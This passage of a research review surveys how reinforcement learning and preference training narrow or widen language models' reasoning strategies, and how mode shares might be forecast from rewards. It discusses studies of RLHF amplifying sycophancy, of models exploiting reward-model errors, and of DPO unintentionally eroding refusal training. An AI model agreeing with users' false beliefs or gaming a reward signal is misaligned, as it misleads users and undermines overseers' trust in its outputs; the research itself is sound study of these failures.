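| 64 | 98% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at the fifth attempt.

### Evidence that coverage shrinks

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in maths, programming and diagram-based problems. For most of the maths tests, they used models that other researchers had trained with GRPO directly from base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from each base model and each trained model. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts at each.

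The researchers also compared which problems the model could solve before and after reinforcement learning. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained version failed on four that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not.

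Lucky guesses could inflate such counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the base model could guess, then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had valid reasoning for five of six problems (they left out a seventh as unclear), and the trained model for four of six. Some correct answers were guesses, but the base model didn't rely on guessing more than the trained model did.

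To follow the change over time, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems without a KL penalty. The table shows its results on 821 similar held-out problems.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss in coverage came later, so a developer who stopped at step 150 would have kept nearly all of the gain and nearly all of the coverage. Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms. Three of the resulting models slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on these problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH500, another maths benchmark. Their claim that base models consistently score higher at large k is therefore too strong for their shorter runs.

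Two checks make simple explanations of the gap less likely. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's did not close the gap, so overconfidence in individual words can't be the whole cause. A KL penalty should preserve variety, but adding one with β at 0.001 greatly lowered pass@128 while leaving pass@1 about the same.

Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the base model could already produce every reasoning path the trained model uses. They rely partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, in the range of the base model's own most typical solutions. This test covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a new idea. If a 1,000-token solution contains one step that the base model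 would take once in 10,000 attempts, that step raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

For comparison, they tested a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The trained model solved more problems than its base model at every k. Supervised training can therefore widen coverage when the examples contain methods the model rarely used before, although Dang and colleagues found that SFT reduced pass@k in their experiments.

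### Evidence that coverage can grow

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite, that prolonged reinforcement learning widened coverage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues describe their results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) as broadly consistent with *ProRL*, with large gains mostly on tasks where the base model's coverage was low. Length of training alone can't explain the disagreement, because coverage in Yue and colleagues' run fell further as training went on.

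It is not obvious how coverage could grow. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if none of the sampled responses to a problem is correct, training has no successful solution to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training samples 16 responses each time the problem comes up, a correct solution would appear about once every 625 times. Growth on such problems probably has to come from training on easier ones.

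Cheng and colleagues tested for this kind of transfer. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps of GRPO. A second Qwen run added 5,000 programming problems. They sampled 1,024 responses to each test problem. The table gives the results for Qwen.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, maths training | Pass@1024, base | Pass@1024, maths training | Pass@1024, maths and code |
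|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73% | 87% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 16% | 33% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12% | 24% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 20% | 26% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 37% | 46% | 100% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 4% | 10% | 34% | 51% | 67% |

Some of these differences mean little. Each AIME has only 30 problems, and the changes after maths training came from two problems in each year. For three of those four problems, the difference was only one to three correct responses out of 1,024. GPQA questions have four choices, so a model guessing at random has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts.

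BoxNet is better evidence, because it has 100 problems and its answers are hard to guess. A model has to plan moves that bring coloured boxes to their targets. Qwen's coverage rose from 34% to 51%, although it had trained only on maths. Gemma's coverage rose from 16% to 30%, but its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3% because it succeeded much less often on the 16 problems it could already solve. This is the reverse of the pattern in the two-problem example. On one problem, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749.

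The CodeContests results show that similar totals can hide large changes in which problems a model solves. After training on maths and code, Qwen no longer solved 22 problems that the base model had solved, and it solved 12 new ones. One of the lost problems asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model got it right in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first, which makes the calculation fast. Every program the trained model wrote ran out of time. The sorting strategy was common before training, so bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain its loss. The experiment doesn't show whether a prompt that suggested sorting would have brought the strategy back.

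### Which format wins

Pass@k counts solved problems and can't show which strategies a model has dropped. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, could follow this more directly because they pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of text. The mixtures contained mathematical documents and up to three sets of worked solutions:

- TinyGSM, where each solution is a short Python function
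- OpenMathInstruct1, where Python code sits between special markers
- OpenMathInstruct2, where solutions are in ordinary language

The researchers then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. They counted how often the models used each format during training.

The small model pretrained on all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within its first pass through the training questions. Its accuracy rose most during the switch, but by the end of training its pass@64 had fallen slightly. The large model, pretrained on the same mixture, switched instead to ordinary language, which had initially been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had enough capacity to learn to answer correctly in ordinary language, while the smaller one had to rely on simple, predictable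 code.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always favour the format that a model uses most often at the start. One small model began with 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and it ended up using TinyGSM's. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate, but the model ended up using OpenMathInstruct1's format and was less accurate than the first one.

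Training changes both how often the model uses each format and how accurate it is with each. If only the frequencies changed, the more accurate format should become more common. Because accuracy changes too, the format that ends up most common probably depends on which one improves fastest. A larger network or more pretraining examples could change which one improves fastest without much changing how often the base model uses each format. This would make the outcome hard to predict from the base model alone.

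With a stronger KL penalty (β of 0.01 instead of 0.001), the small model still wrote some solutions in ordinary language and reached similar accuracy, and its pass@64 did not fall. With no penalty, the results were much the same as with β at 0.001.

Training did more than select a format. The large models were trained only on GSM8K, but their accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems rose by 4 to 10 percentage points. GPT-4.5 classified most of the errors that training corrected as misreadings of the question or faulty reasoning, not arithmetic mistakes.

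### Counting routes to a solution

A model can use the same strategy in different formats, such as doing the same algebra in Python or in prose. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared what they call reasoning routes. Two responses follow different routes if they represent the problem differently or depend on a different main idea, for example if one simplifies an equation and the other searches through every case. Differences in notation, arithmetic mistakes or the final answer don't make two routes different.

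The study sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from both Qwen3-14B-Base and its maths-trained version. One language model described the strategy in each response, then grouped the descriptions without being shown which model had written the response or whether it was correct. A second language model checked this work.

The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 0.38 to 0.78. It fell on all six benchmarks, with the largest drop on programming. One programming question asks for the smallest difference between two list elements that are at least a given distance apart. Of the base model's 16 responses, eight used binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list, six compared pairs one by one, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the trained model's responses used binary search. Losing the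 pairwise method may do little harm, since it is slow on long lists.

Training also introduced new routes. Of the trained model's 3,840 responses, 487 (12.7%) followed a route absent from the 16 base responses to the same question. On a question about finding two text patterns near each other, all 16 base responses compared every pair of matches, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search.

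This doesn't prove that the routes were new to the model. If the base model uses a route 5% of the time, a batch of 16 responses will miss it 44% of the time. Even a route it uses 17% of the time has a 5% chance of being missed. The base model could already use binary search, because it did so on the other question.

The 12.7% also needs a baseline. Suppose a base model uses one route 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each. With no further training, a new response from that model would have an 8.8% chance of using a route absent from an earlier batch of 16 responses. Comparing two batches from the real base model would show how much of the 12.7% exceeds this sampling effect.

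### How training on one problem changes strategy on another

Cheng and colleagues propose a simplified two-stage model to explain how maths training could change BoxNet results. The model picks a strategy z for a problem x, then uses that strategy to produce an answer. Each strategy has a score, θ_z · φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of numbers describing the problem's features and θ_z contains the adjustable weights for that strategy. Strategies with higher scores are more likely to be picked.

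Training raises the scores of strategies that worked on x by changing their weights in the direction of φ(x). This also changes the scores on any other problem x′ with overlapping features. The overlap is

c = φ(x′) · φ(x) / |φ(x)|²

The first theorem states how far the change carries over. For a single training problem,

P_after(z | x′) ∝ P_before(z | x′) × [P_after(z | x) / P_before(z | x)]^c

With several training problems, the bracketed factors multiply. Suppose training on one problem raises the model's use of algebra on that problem from 50% to 90% of attempts and lowers its use of enumeration (trying every case) from 50% to 10%. On a second problem, the model starts out using algebra in 30% of attempts and enumeration in 70%. After the same training, its use of algebra on the second problem rises to 56% if the overlap is 0.5 and to 79% if the overlap is 1. If only enumeration can solve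 the second problem, the model's chance of solving it falls from at most 70% to at most 44% in the first case and 21% in the second.

As the KL penalty approaches zero, only the strategies with the most support survive on the second problem. To find a strategy's support, we add up the overlaps of all the training problems on which it is valid. The surviving strategies keep their base-model proportions. The chance of picking a valid strategy is then

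base share of strategies that survive and are valid / base share of all strategies that survive

Reinforcement learning that removes a strategy can make a model more likely to solve some problems and unable to solve others. Suppose a model uses algebra on 40% of attempts, geometry on 35% and enumeration on 25%, and training removes enumeration while keeping the other two in the same proportion. The model then uses geometry on 47% of attempts, which helps with problems that only geometry can solve, but it can no longer solve problems that require enumeration.

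A second theorem gives conditions under which these changes shrink or widen coverage. It assumes that a response succeeds whenever its strategy is valid. With 1,024 attempts and the theorem's threshold α set at 20%, the conditions are:

- Coverage shrinks by more than 10 percentage points if training removes every valid strategy on at least 20% of problems, and no more than 5% of problems had a base success rate of 0.29% or less.
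- Coverage grows by more than 5 points if at least 20% of problems had a base success rate of 0.024% or less, and no more than 5% have a rate of 0.29% or less after training.

Coverage at large k thus depends mainly on problems that a model solves about once in k attempts, which have little effect on average accuracy. This helps reconcile the results of Yue and colleagues with those of *ProRL*. Training can reduce coverage substantially if the base model already solves nearly every problem occasionally. If the base model almost never succeeds, training can increase coverage substantially, even just by making rare strategies more common.

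The theory explains the results better than it predicts them. Cheng and colleagues don't measure the features or overlaps in a real network, so they can't say in advance whether maths training will help with BoxNet. They also assume that the features of different training problems don't overlap. And they fix the list of strategies from the start, so the theory can show that wider coverage doesn't require a new strategy, but not that training never creates one.

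The same model suggests why SFT can cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Right-or-wrong rewards support every valid strategy, whereas SFT supports only the strategies in its training examples. After SFT on maths solutions written by a larger Qwen model, Gemma did worse on all 14 benchmarks outside maths, while Qwen did worse on 10. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the larger Qwen model's strategies suited Qwen better than Gemma.

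### Early choices in a solution

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, attribute much of the loss to training data in which worked solutions often begin with an unexplained choice, such as whether to write code. The researchers call this a fork in the road. A model trained on such solutions can't learn the reason for the choice, so it may learn irrelevant cues instead and become confident in them.

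The test used small models on an artificial task. Each problem lists equations linking variables along two chains, only one of which leads to the target variable. In one version of the training solutions, the first step follows the correct chain without explaining why. In the other, the solution works backwards from the target, which removes the need to choose between chains.

When the solutions left the choice unexplained, pass@1 rose steadily during SFT, but pass@k at large k rose and then fell. The models also became as confident on wrong branches as on right ones, and just reordering the equations could change which branch they chose. With the backward solutions, coverage stayed near 100%. When the researchers returned to the forward order but added one sentence explaining the choice, pass@32 stayed at essentially 100% through 16 passes over the data. The loss was therefore caused by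 the unexplained choice, not the direction of the solution.

Nguyen and colleagues mostly studied SFT, but they also ran GRPO on this task. Coverage shrank when the model had first learned from solutions with the unexplained choice, but not when it had first learned from the backward solutions. The earlier training data can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning reduces coverage, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' experiments on pretraining mixtures.

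A dataset can be balanced overall and still teach a model to be narrow on each problem. In a test with school maths problems, two versions of the training data each had half of the solutions in code and half in ordinary language. When each problem appeared with only one kind of solution, the model learned to commit to one kind per problem, and pass@k at large k fell sharply. When each problem appeared with both kinds, it fell only slightly.

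The proposed decoding remedy needs no retraining. For each attempt, the researchers picked the first token uniformly at random from the eight most probable and let the model continue. Late in training, this gave models fine-tuned on maths solutions substantially higher pass@k than ordinary sampling did. The models could therefore still recover much of the missing coverage when they began with a different token.

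The method's advantage over raising the temperature was much smaller. For the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after eight passes, pass@64 was 91% with varied first tokens and 90% with a temperature of 1.3, and pass@1 was 42% and 41% respectively. The gap was wider early in training, when there was less lost coverage to recover. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method explores alternative strategies better than added randomness does, but the late-training results hardly support this.

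The first word of a response can still affect which strategy a model uses. In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, starting with "Okay" tended to produce long reasoning with repeated checks, while "To" tended to produce a short, direct solution. Enforcing the longer style raised accuracy by up to 60% on arithmetic in unusual number bases, but hurt performance on easy factual questions. In one example, a small model named Athens as the capital of Greece after a plain opening but Thessaloniki after "Okay". By default, these models often failed to choose the strategy that suited the problem.

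### Changing the training instead

Mathematical work on a simpler task suggests that a model can keep losing strategies after it stops making mistakes. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer network that finds paths through a graph. The paper shows that under policy gradient, the method behind PPO and GRPO, the variety of paths keeps shrinking even after every training answer is correct.

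In Wang and colleagues' analysis, a correct path earns a reward of 1 and any other path earns 0, so each update amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. Even when all answers are correct, some paths will appear in a batch more often than others by chance, and the update makes those paths more likely in the next batch. GRPO would stop updating once all answers were correct, because every response in a group would have the same reward. In the same analysis, a KL penalty preserved variety but could reduce accuracy somewhat.

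In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replace the reverse KL penalty with forward KL or a related measure. They compute it on responses drawn from the model before training, so it keeps pulling the model back towards strategies it has stopped using, which they compare to rehearsal. They report that this raised both pass@1 and pass@k on maths and database queries and prevented forgetting on other tasks.

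The method in *Beyond Mode Collapse* builds its target from the current model's responses instead. On a set of hard optimisation puzzles, its solutions scored 43.9% on a measure of quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. The method can preserve a strategy only while it still appears among the samples, whereas rehearsing the original model's responses can also restore one that has disappeared.

### What would show that a strategy is new

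Reinforcement learning is most likely to remove strategies that rarely succeed on the training problems, even when they are the only ones that work on other problems. These strategies can be common in the base model, as the sorting program shows. Training tends to amplify strategies that a model of a given size can learn to carry out reliably, sometimes including ones that the base model hardly used.

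*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* proposes a practical test of whether training expands what a model can do. The trained model must solve problems that the base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts. Gemma passes this test on a BoxNet problem, where its successes rose from 0 to 749. But no successes in 1,024 attempts is still compatible with a base success rate of up to about 0.29%, so perhaps the base model could already produce a workable plan, though very rarely. A plan that appears once in several hundred attempts is nearly useless to a user, but its existence would mean that training made an existing strategy more common rather than creating a new one.

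Stronger evidence would need several checks on the base model. Researchers could give it a hint or the first step of the supposed new strategy and see whether it can finish. If it can, training has probably changed the model's choice of strategy rather than its ability to carry it out. They could also measure the probability the base model assigns to the decisive step, rather than perplexity, which averages over the whole solution.

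Zhao and colleagues tracked only formats that they had put into the pretraining data, so their experiments show how reinforcement learning selects among existing formats, but not whether it can produce a new one. The clearest test of that would extend their method by pretraining a model on text that leaves out a strategy, training it with rewards, and checking whether the strategy appears.

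## Whether the losses can be forecast from the reward

Researchers usually find out which modes a model has lost by training it and counting the modes that remain. A forecast would take less compute, and developers could act on it before training. The reweighting formula for the optimum under a KL penalty seems to offer one, because its inputs (the reference model's probabilities, the rewards and β) are all available beforehand.

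Anyone with access to the reference model and the reward model could attempt the forecast for a given prompt:

1. Draw many responses from the reference model.
2. Sort them into modes.
3. Score each response with the reward model.
4. Give each response a weight of exp(reward/β), add up the weights in each mode, and divide by the total for all modes.

The results are the shares each mode would have if training reached its optimum. The scores include any typicality bias in the reward. In RLHF the reference model is usually the model after SFT, so the forecast does not cover losses from SFT. Those made up most of the loss in Olmo 3's Think models and in the Tulu poems.

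### Which modes grow as the penalty relaxes

Write t for 1/β, so that t is zero under an infinitely strong penalty and rises as developers weaken it. Let I be 1 for a response in the mode of interest and 0 for any other response. At the optimum, the mode's share is

share(t) = E[I exp(t r)] / E[exp(t r)]

where E is the average over the reference model's responses. The slope of this curve at t = 0 is a covariance:

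E[I r] − E[I] E[r] = Cov(I, r)

E[I] is the mode's base share, and E[I r] is that share times the mode's mean reward, so

slope = base share × (mean reward of the mode − mean reward of all responses)

A mode therefore grows at first if its responses score above the overall average, and shrinks if they score below it.

Suppose that 30% of a model's sea poems are free verse, the rest rhyme, and free verse scores 0.2 below the overall mean. At β = 1, the rule predicts that free verse falls to 24%. If all poems of the same form earn the same reward, the exact figure is 24.4%. At β = 0.1, the rule predicts −30%, which is impossible, and the exact figure is 2.4%. The rule can therefore be very inaccurate about the size of the change when the penalty is weak.

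The same equation gives the slope at any other t if the share and both means come from the optimum at that t. Biologists call it the replicator equation and use it to describe how types fitter than the population average spread. The overall mean reward rises with t, so a mode with moderate rewards can gain share under a strong penalty and lose it as the penalty weakens.

### Sycophancy as a test case

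Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this kind of rule to a model's tendency to agree with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They treat agreement and correction as the two possible kinds of response. They write β for the inverse of the penalty's strength. In the usual notation, the share of agreeing responses changes by exactly

p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z

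Here p is the base share of agreeing responses, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(reward/β) over agreeing and correcting responses, and Z is the average over all responses. Under a strong penalty, whether the share of agreeing responses rises or falls depends only on which kind of response has the higher mean reward.

A model that is confident of its facts is almost immune, as the researchers infer from p(1 − p) being close to zero, but only while the rewards differ little relative to β. If 1% of responses agree with the user but their average weight is 100 times that of the rest, agreement rises to 50%. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.46 is enough to do this.

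Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the people who compare responses. If the reward model can fit their choices exactly, agreement has the higher mean reward when the log-odds of choosing it over a correction are positive on average. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth. They choose it in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so correction has a slightly higher mean reward.

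To see how common such gaps are, the researchers added pressure from the user to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher mean score.

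They then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward, to test whether the sign of the gap predicts behaviour. Sycophancy became more common as N grew on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and rarer on the others.

This result is partly built in, because choosing the highest-scoring response tends to favour the kind that scores higher. It is still a real test, because the researchers measured the gaps on responses from a different model. But best-of-N leaves the network unchanged, and they predicted only the direction of the change. They also report that, over the full set of prompts, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT model. Counting the prompts where the gap favoured agreement could not have predicted this, because they were a minority. The overall direction also depends on how large the gaps are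 and how often the model already agrees.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

At the new optimum, agreement is no more common than it was in the reference model. Of the models that meet this condition, the corrected model is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. If agreeing responses have four times the average weight and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.14. The algebra would work for any two modes, so a developer could protect free verse by subtracting a similar penalty from the reward for rhymed poems.

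Shapira and colleagues proved these properties but did not train a model with the correction. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The method needs a program that can reliably recognise agreement, and a model in training may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. It also does not remove any sycophancy already present in the reference model.

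### Why mean rewards are not enough

With a weaker penalty, the spread of rewards within a mode starts to matter. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mode's weight before rescaling is

base share × exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²))

The spread term grows with the square of 1/β, while the mean term grows in proportion to 1/β, so the spread term is larger once 1/β is large enough. Suppose a model writes experimental and conventional poems equally often. The experimental poems have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the conventional ones have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The two kinds have equal weight when 1/β is about 1.04.

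| β | Experimental | Conventional | Conventional, if forecast from the means alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 53% | 56% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 50.5% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 28% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 92% |

The share of conventional poems never rises above 53%, and then it falls almost to zero. A forecast from the means alone correctly predicts the direction of change while 1/β is below 1.04, but it is badly wrong soon after.

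The bottom row should not be taken literally, however. At β = 0.2, most of the experimental poems' weight comes from poems that score around 5, which is five standard deviations above their mean. Only about one experimental poem in 3.5 million would score that high. Real reward scores are bounded, so such poems may not exist. And when a reward model gives a response an extremely high score, the score may be a mistake. The forecast could then predict the optimum correctly but be useless as a guide to quality, because the growing mode would consist of text that the reward model overrates.

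Weighting the sampled responses individually, as in step 4, avoids assuming a normal distribution, but when β is small, a few responses get nearly all the weight and the effective sample shrinks. If the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, n samples are equivalent to only about n × exp(−σ²/β²) equally weighted ones. Ten thousand samples are equivalent to about 3,700 if β equals σ, 180 if β is half of σ, and one if β is a third of σ. Slocum and colleagues call values of β between 0.01 and 0.1 typical. At those values, forecasting by direct sampling is feasible only if the rewards for a prompt vary little.

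### Modes too rare to learn from

A mode that makes up one response in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, in which case the forecast would omit it. Yet if its reward were 1 higher than that of every other response, the optimal model at β = 0.1 would produce it 69% of the time. Real training also relies on samples, so it has the same problem.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small language models pretrained on millions of simulated puzzle games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often the pretraining games showed a player switching tools in time, then trained the models with GRPO and no KL penalty.

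When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training cut the small probability that the models had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half. The mean-reward rule would have predicted an increase, since switching was the better choice at that point.

A count that the researchers computed from the base model before training did predict the outcome. GRPO learns by comparing the attempts in a group, so a run can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. The count is the expected number of such groups in a run. A run had an even chance of learning to switch when the count was about 35, a one-in-ten chance at 10, and a nine-in-ten chance at 80. Where the switch occurred in 1 in 232 decisions, the count implied that a longer run could succeed. The researchers gave 20 runs four or eight times the usual budget, and 15 of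 them learned to switch, against a prediction of 15.1.

This is a good example of a tested forecast, but it concerns whether a behaviour takes off, not what share it will have. The figure of 35 also won't apply to other models. The researchers fitted it to 400 of their own runs, and it changed when they varied the learning rate, the optimiser or the size of the model.

### Changes that spread between prompts

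The forecast treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. In the puzzle games, a run usually learned to switch tools on all nine test obstacles or on none. In one run, the model's probability of switching on one obstacle rose by 93 percentage points, even though it never tried the alternative tool there during training. Cheng and colleagues saw similar transfer from maths to planning.

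The mix of training prompts matters even without any spreading. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that could reason in more than one style and were trained on two types of problem, evaluation and inversion. When evaluation problems made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the training set, the share of forward-style reasoning after training closely matched that percentage. Training had matched each type of problem with the style that solved it best. Looking only at the totals for the 90% run could therefore give the false impression that the reward favoured forward reasoning in general. A forecaster should predict the behaviour on each prompt separately, then average over the prompts that users will send.

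### Near-ties and the real strength of the penalty

If two modes earn almost the same reward, a tiny error in the scores can reverse the forecast. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that, without regularisation, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimal choice from one option to another. If the model divides its probability evenly between m tied options, such a change can move (m − 1)/m of it, or 90% for ten equally good openings for a poem.

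Xu also proves that an entropy bonus removes the jump. With a bonus of weight α and a discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, the next-token probabilities change by at most

(change in reward) / (2α(1 − γ))

This is a weak guarantee at realistic settings. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 could move half of the probability. The KL penalty similarly makes the prediction change continuously with the reward instead of jumping, but the change is steep when β is small. At β = 0.01, an error of 0.05 in the reward gap multiplies the predicted odds by 148. A forecaster who has the exact reward model used in training avoids this problem, but one who has only the preference data, or a reward model trained separately on the same data, still faces it.

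The β in a published recipe can also be misleading. Some developers periodically reset the reference model to the current state of the model in training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each round reaches its optimum, k rounds have the same effect as a single run with β divided by k. A developer who sets β at 0.1 and runs four rounds is therefore aiming at the optimum for a β of 0.025. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower β scored similarly on the reward model, but resets scored clearly better on the true reward, so the two do not produce the same model in practice. Stopping early leaves a model closer to its reference than the optimum for its β would be.

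### When DPO moves probability elsewhere

In theory DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the same forecast should apply. But the DPO loss depends only on how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss can therefore fall while both become less likely and probability shifts to other responses.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" became much more likely. They attribute this to the two answers having similar internal representations. The update pushes the model along the difference between them, which leaves out most of what they have in common, including the fact that both are negative.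 The update can therefore make an unrelated word, or one with the opposite meaning, more likely.

The effect can also undo safety training. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The reward implied by those pairs was higher for refusals, so a forecast based on it would have wrongly predicted a rise in the refusal rate.

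Displacement is partly predictable from the data and the model together. Razin and colleagues add up the network's internal vectors over the tokens of each response to get H⁺ for the preferred response and H⁻ for the rejected one, then compute

CHES score = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Removing high-scoring pairs before training prevented the fall in refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

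*ECHO* (2026) describes a more extreme failure, in which a model ends up repeating a single token. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to rank responses about driving, using a loss that scores each response by its average log-probability per token. The model picked the best response in 99.5% of held-out lists, but nearly all the text it generated was the meaningless fragment "textt", which the original model had ranked among its least likely tokens. The same kind of collapse happened in 14 of 17 model lineages, in some cases only after several times the normal amount of training.

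A shift in the network's final activations caused the collapse. The shift was nearly the same for preferred and rejected responses, so it hardly changed the gap between them and had little effect on the ranking loss. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, but adding random shifts of the same size did not.

Ordinary DPO did not collapse in these experiments, even with three times the training. It stops increasing the preferred response's lead at about 0.3 log-units per token, whereas the loss that collapsed keeps increasing it to about 42. These results are a reason to distrust ranking accuracy as a sign that training went well, but not to distrust every forecast about DPO. Across 17 Llama-2 runs on a general preference dataset, the runs that ranked held-out responses more accurately tended to produce text that two outside reward models scored lower, with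 correlations of −0.78 and −0.79.

### Models that look alike before training

A forecast from samples assumes that two models with the same output will respond to training in the same way. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested this with copies of a partly pretrained OLMo-2-1B. Each copy was pretrained on a final 500 million tokens of one type of text, then went through identical SFT and DPO. One copy finished pretraining on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them.

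After SFT the two copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. DPO then reduced the web copy's refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. Under GRPO with a reward for finding greatest common divisors, the losses were 16.9 and 6.1 points, although both copies learned the arithmetic equally well.

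The order of the text mattered as well as its content. Two copies received the same safety and web text in opposite orders, and the copy that received the safety text last lost far fewer refusals. On one test, it lost 2.6 points, while the other copy lost 12.7.

Neither reward concerned refusal, so these losses are another case of training on some prompts changing behaviour on others. A forecaster who sampled both copies after SFT would have found similar refusal rates and no reason to expect different results. The effect may be small in fully trained models, because the protection fell from 9.1 points when the final stretch was 1% of earlier pretraining to 3.0 points at 0.1% and about 0.5 points at 0.01%. The copies may also have differed in ways that refusal rates do not capture, such as how close each was to complying when it refused.

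### What a direct test would look like

No published study seems to have forecast the shares of a language model's styles, viewpoints or personas from reward-model scores and then checked them after training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, made and checked a related forecast for DPO. They used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features in the responses of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. For each group, they measured how much more often its features appeared in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and used the difference to predict how the model's own responses would change. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes, and for 58% when made for specific kinds of prompt, many of which made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method also flagged preference pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the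 trained model scored lower on safety.

This suggests that preference data contain much of the information a forecaster needs. But a feature can become more common without any mode disappearing, and Bhalla and colleagues checked their predictions on prompts from the same dataset.

A direct test could start from a model with public checkpoints, such as Olmo 3 after SFT, and a fixed reward model. The researchers would choose prompts whose responses fall into easily recognised modes, such as the form of a poem or the comparison in a metaphor about time. They would draw at least 10,000 responses to each prompt, score them, and publish the predicted share of each mode for several values of β before any training. The largest β should be at least half the standard deviation of the rewards, so that the forecast depends on more than a few samples.

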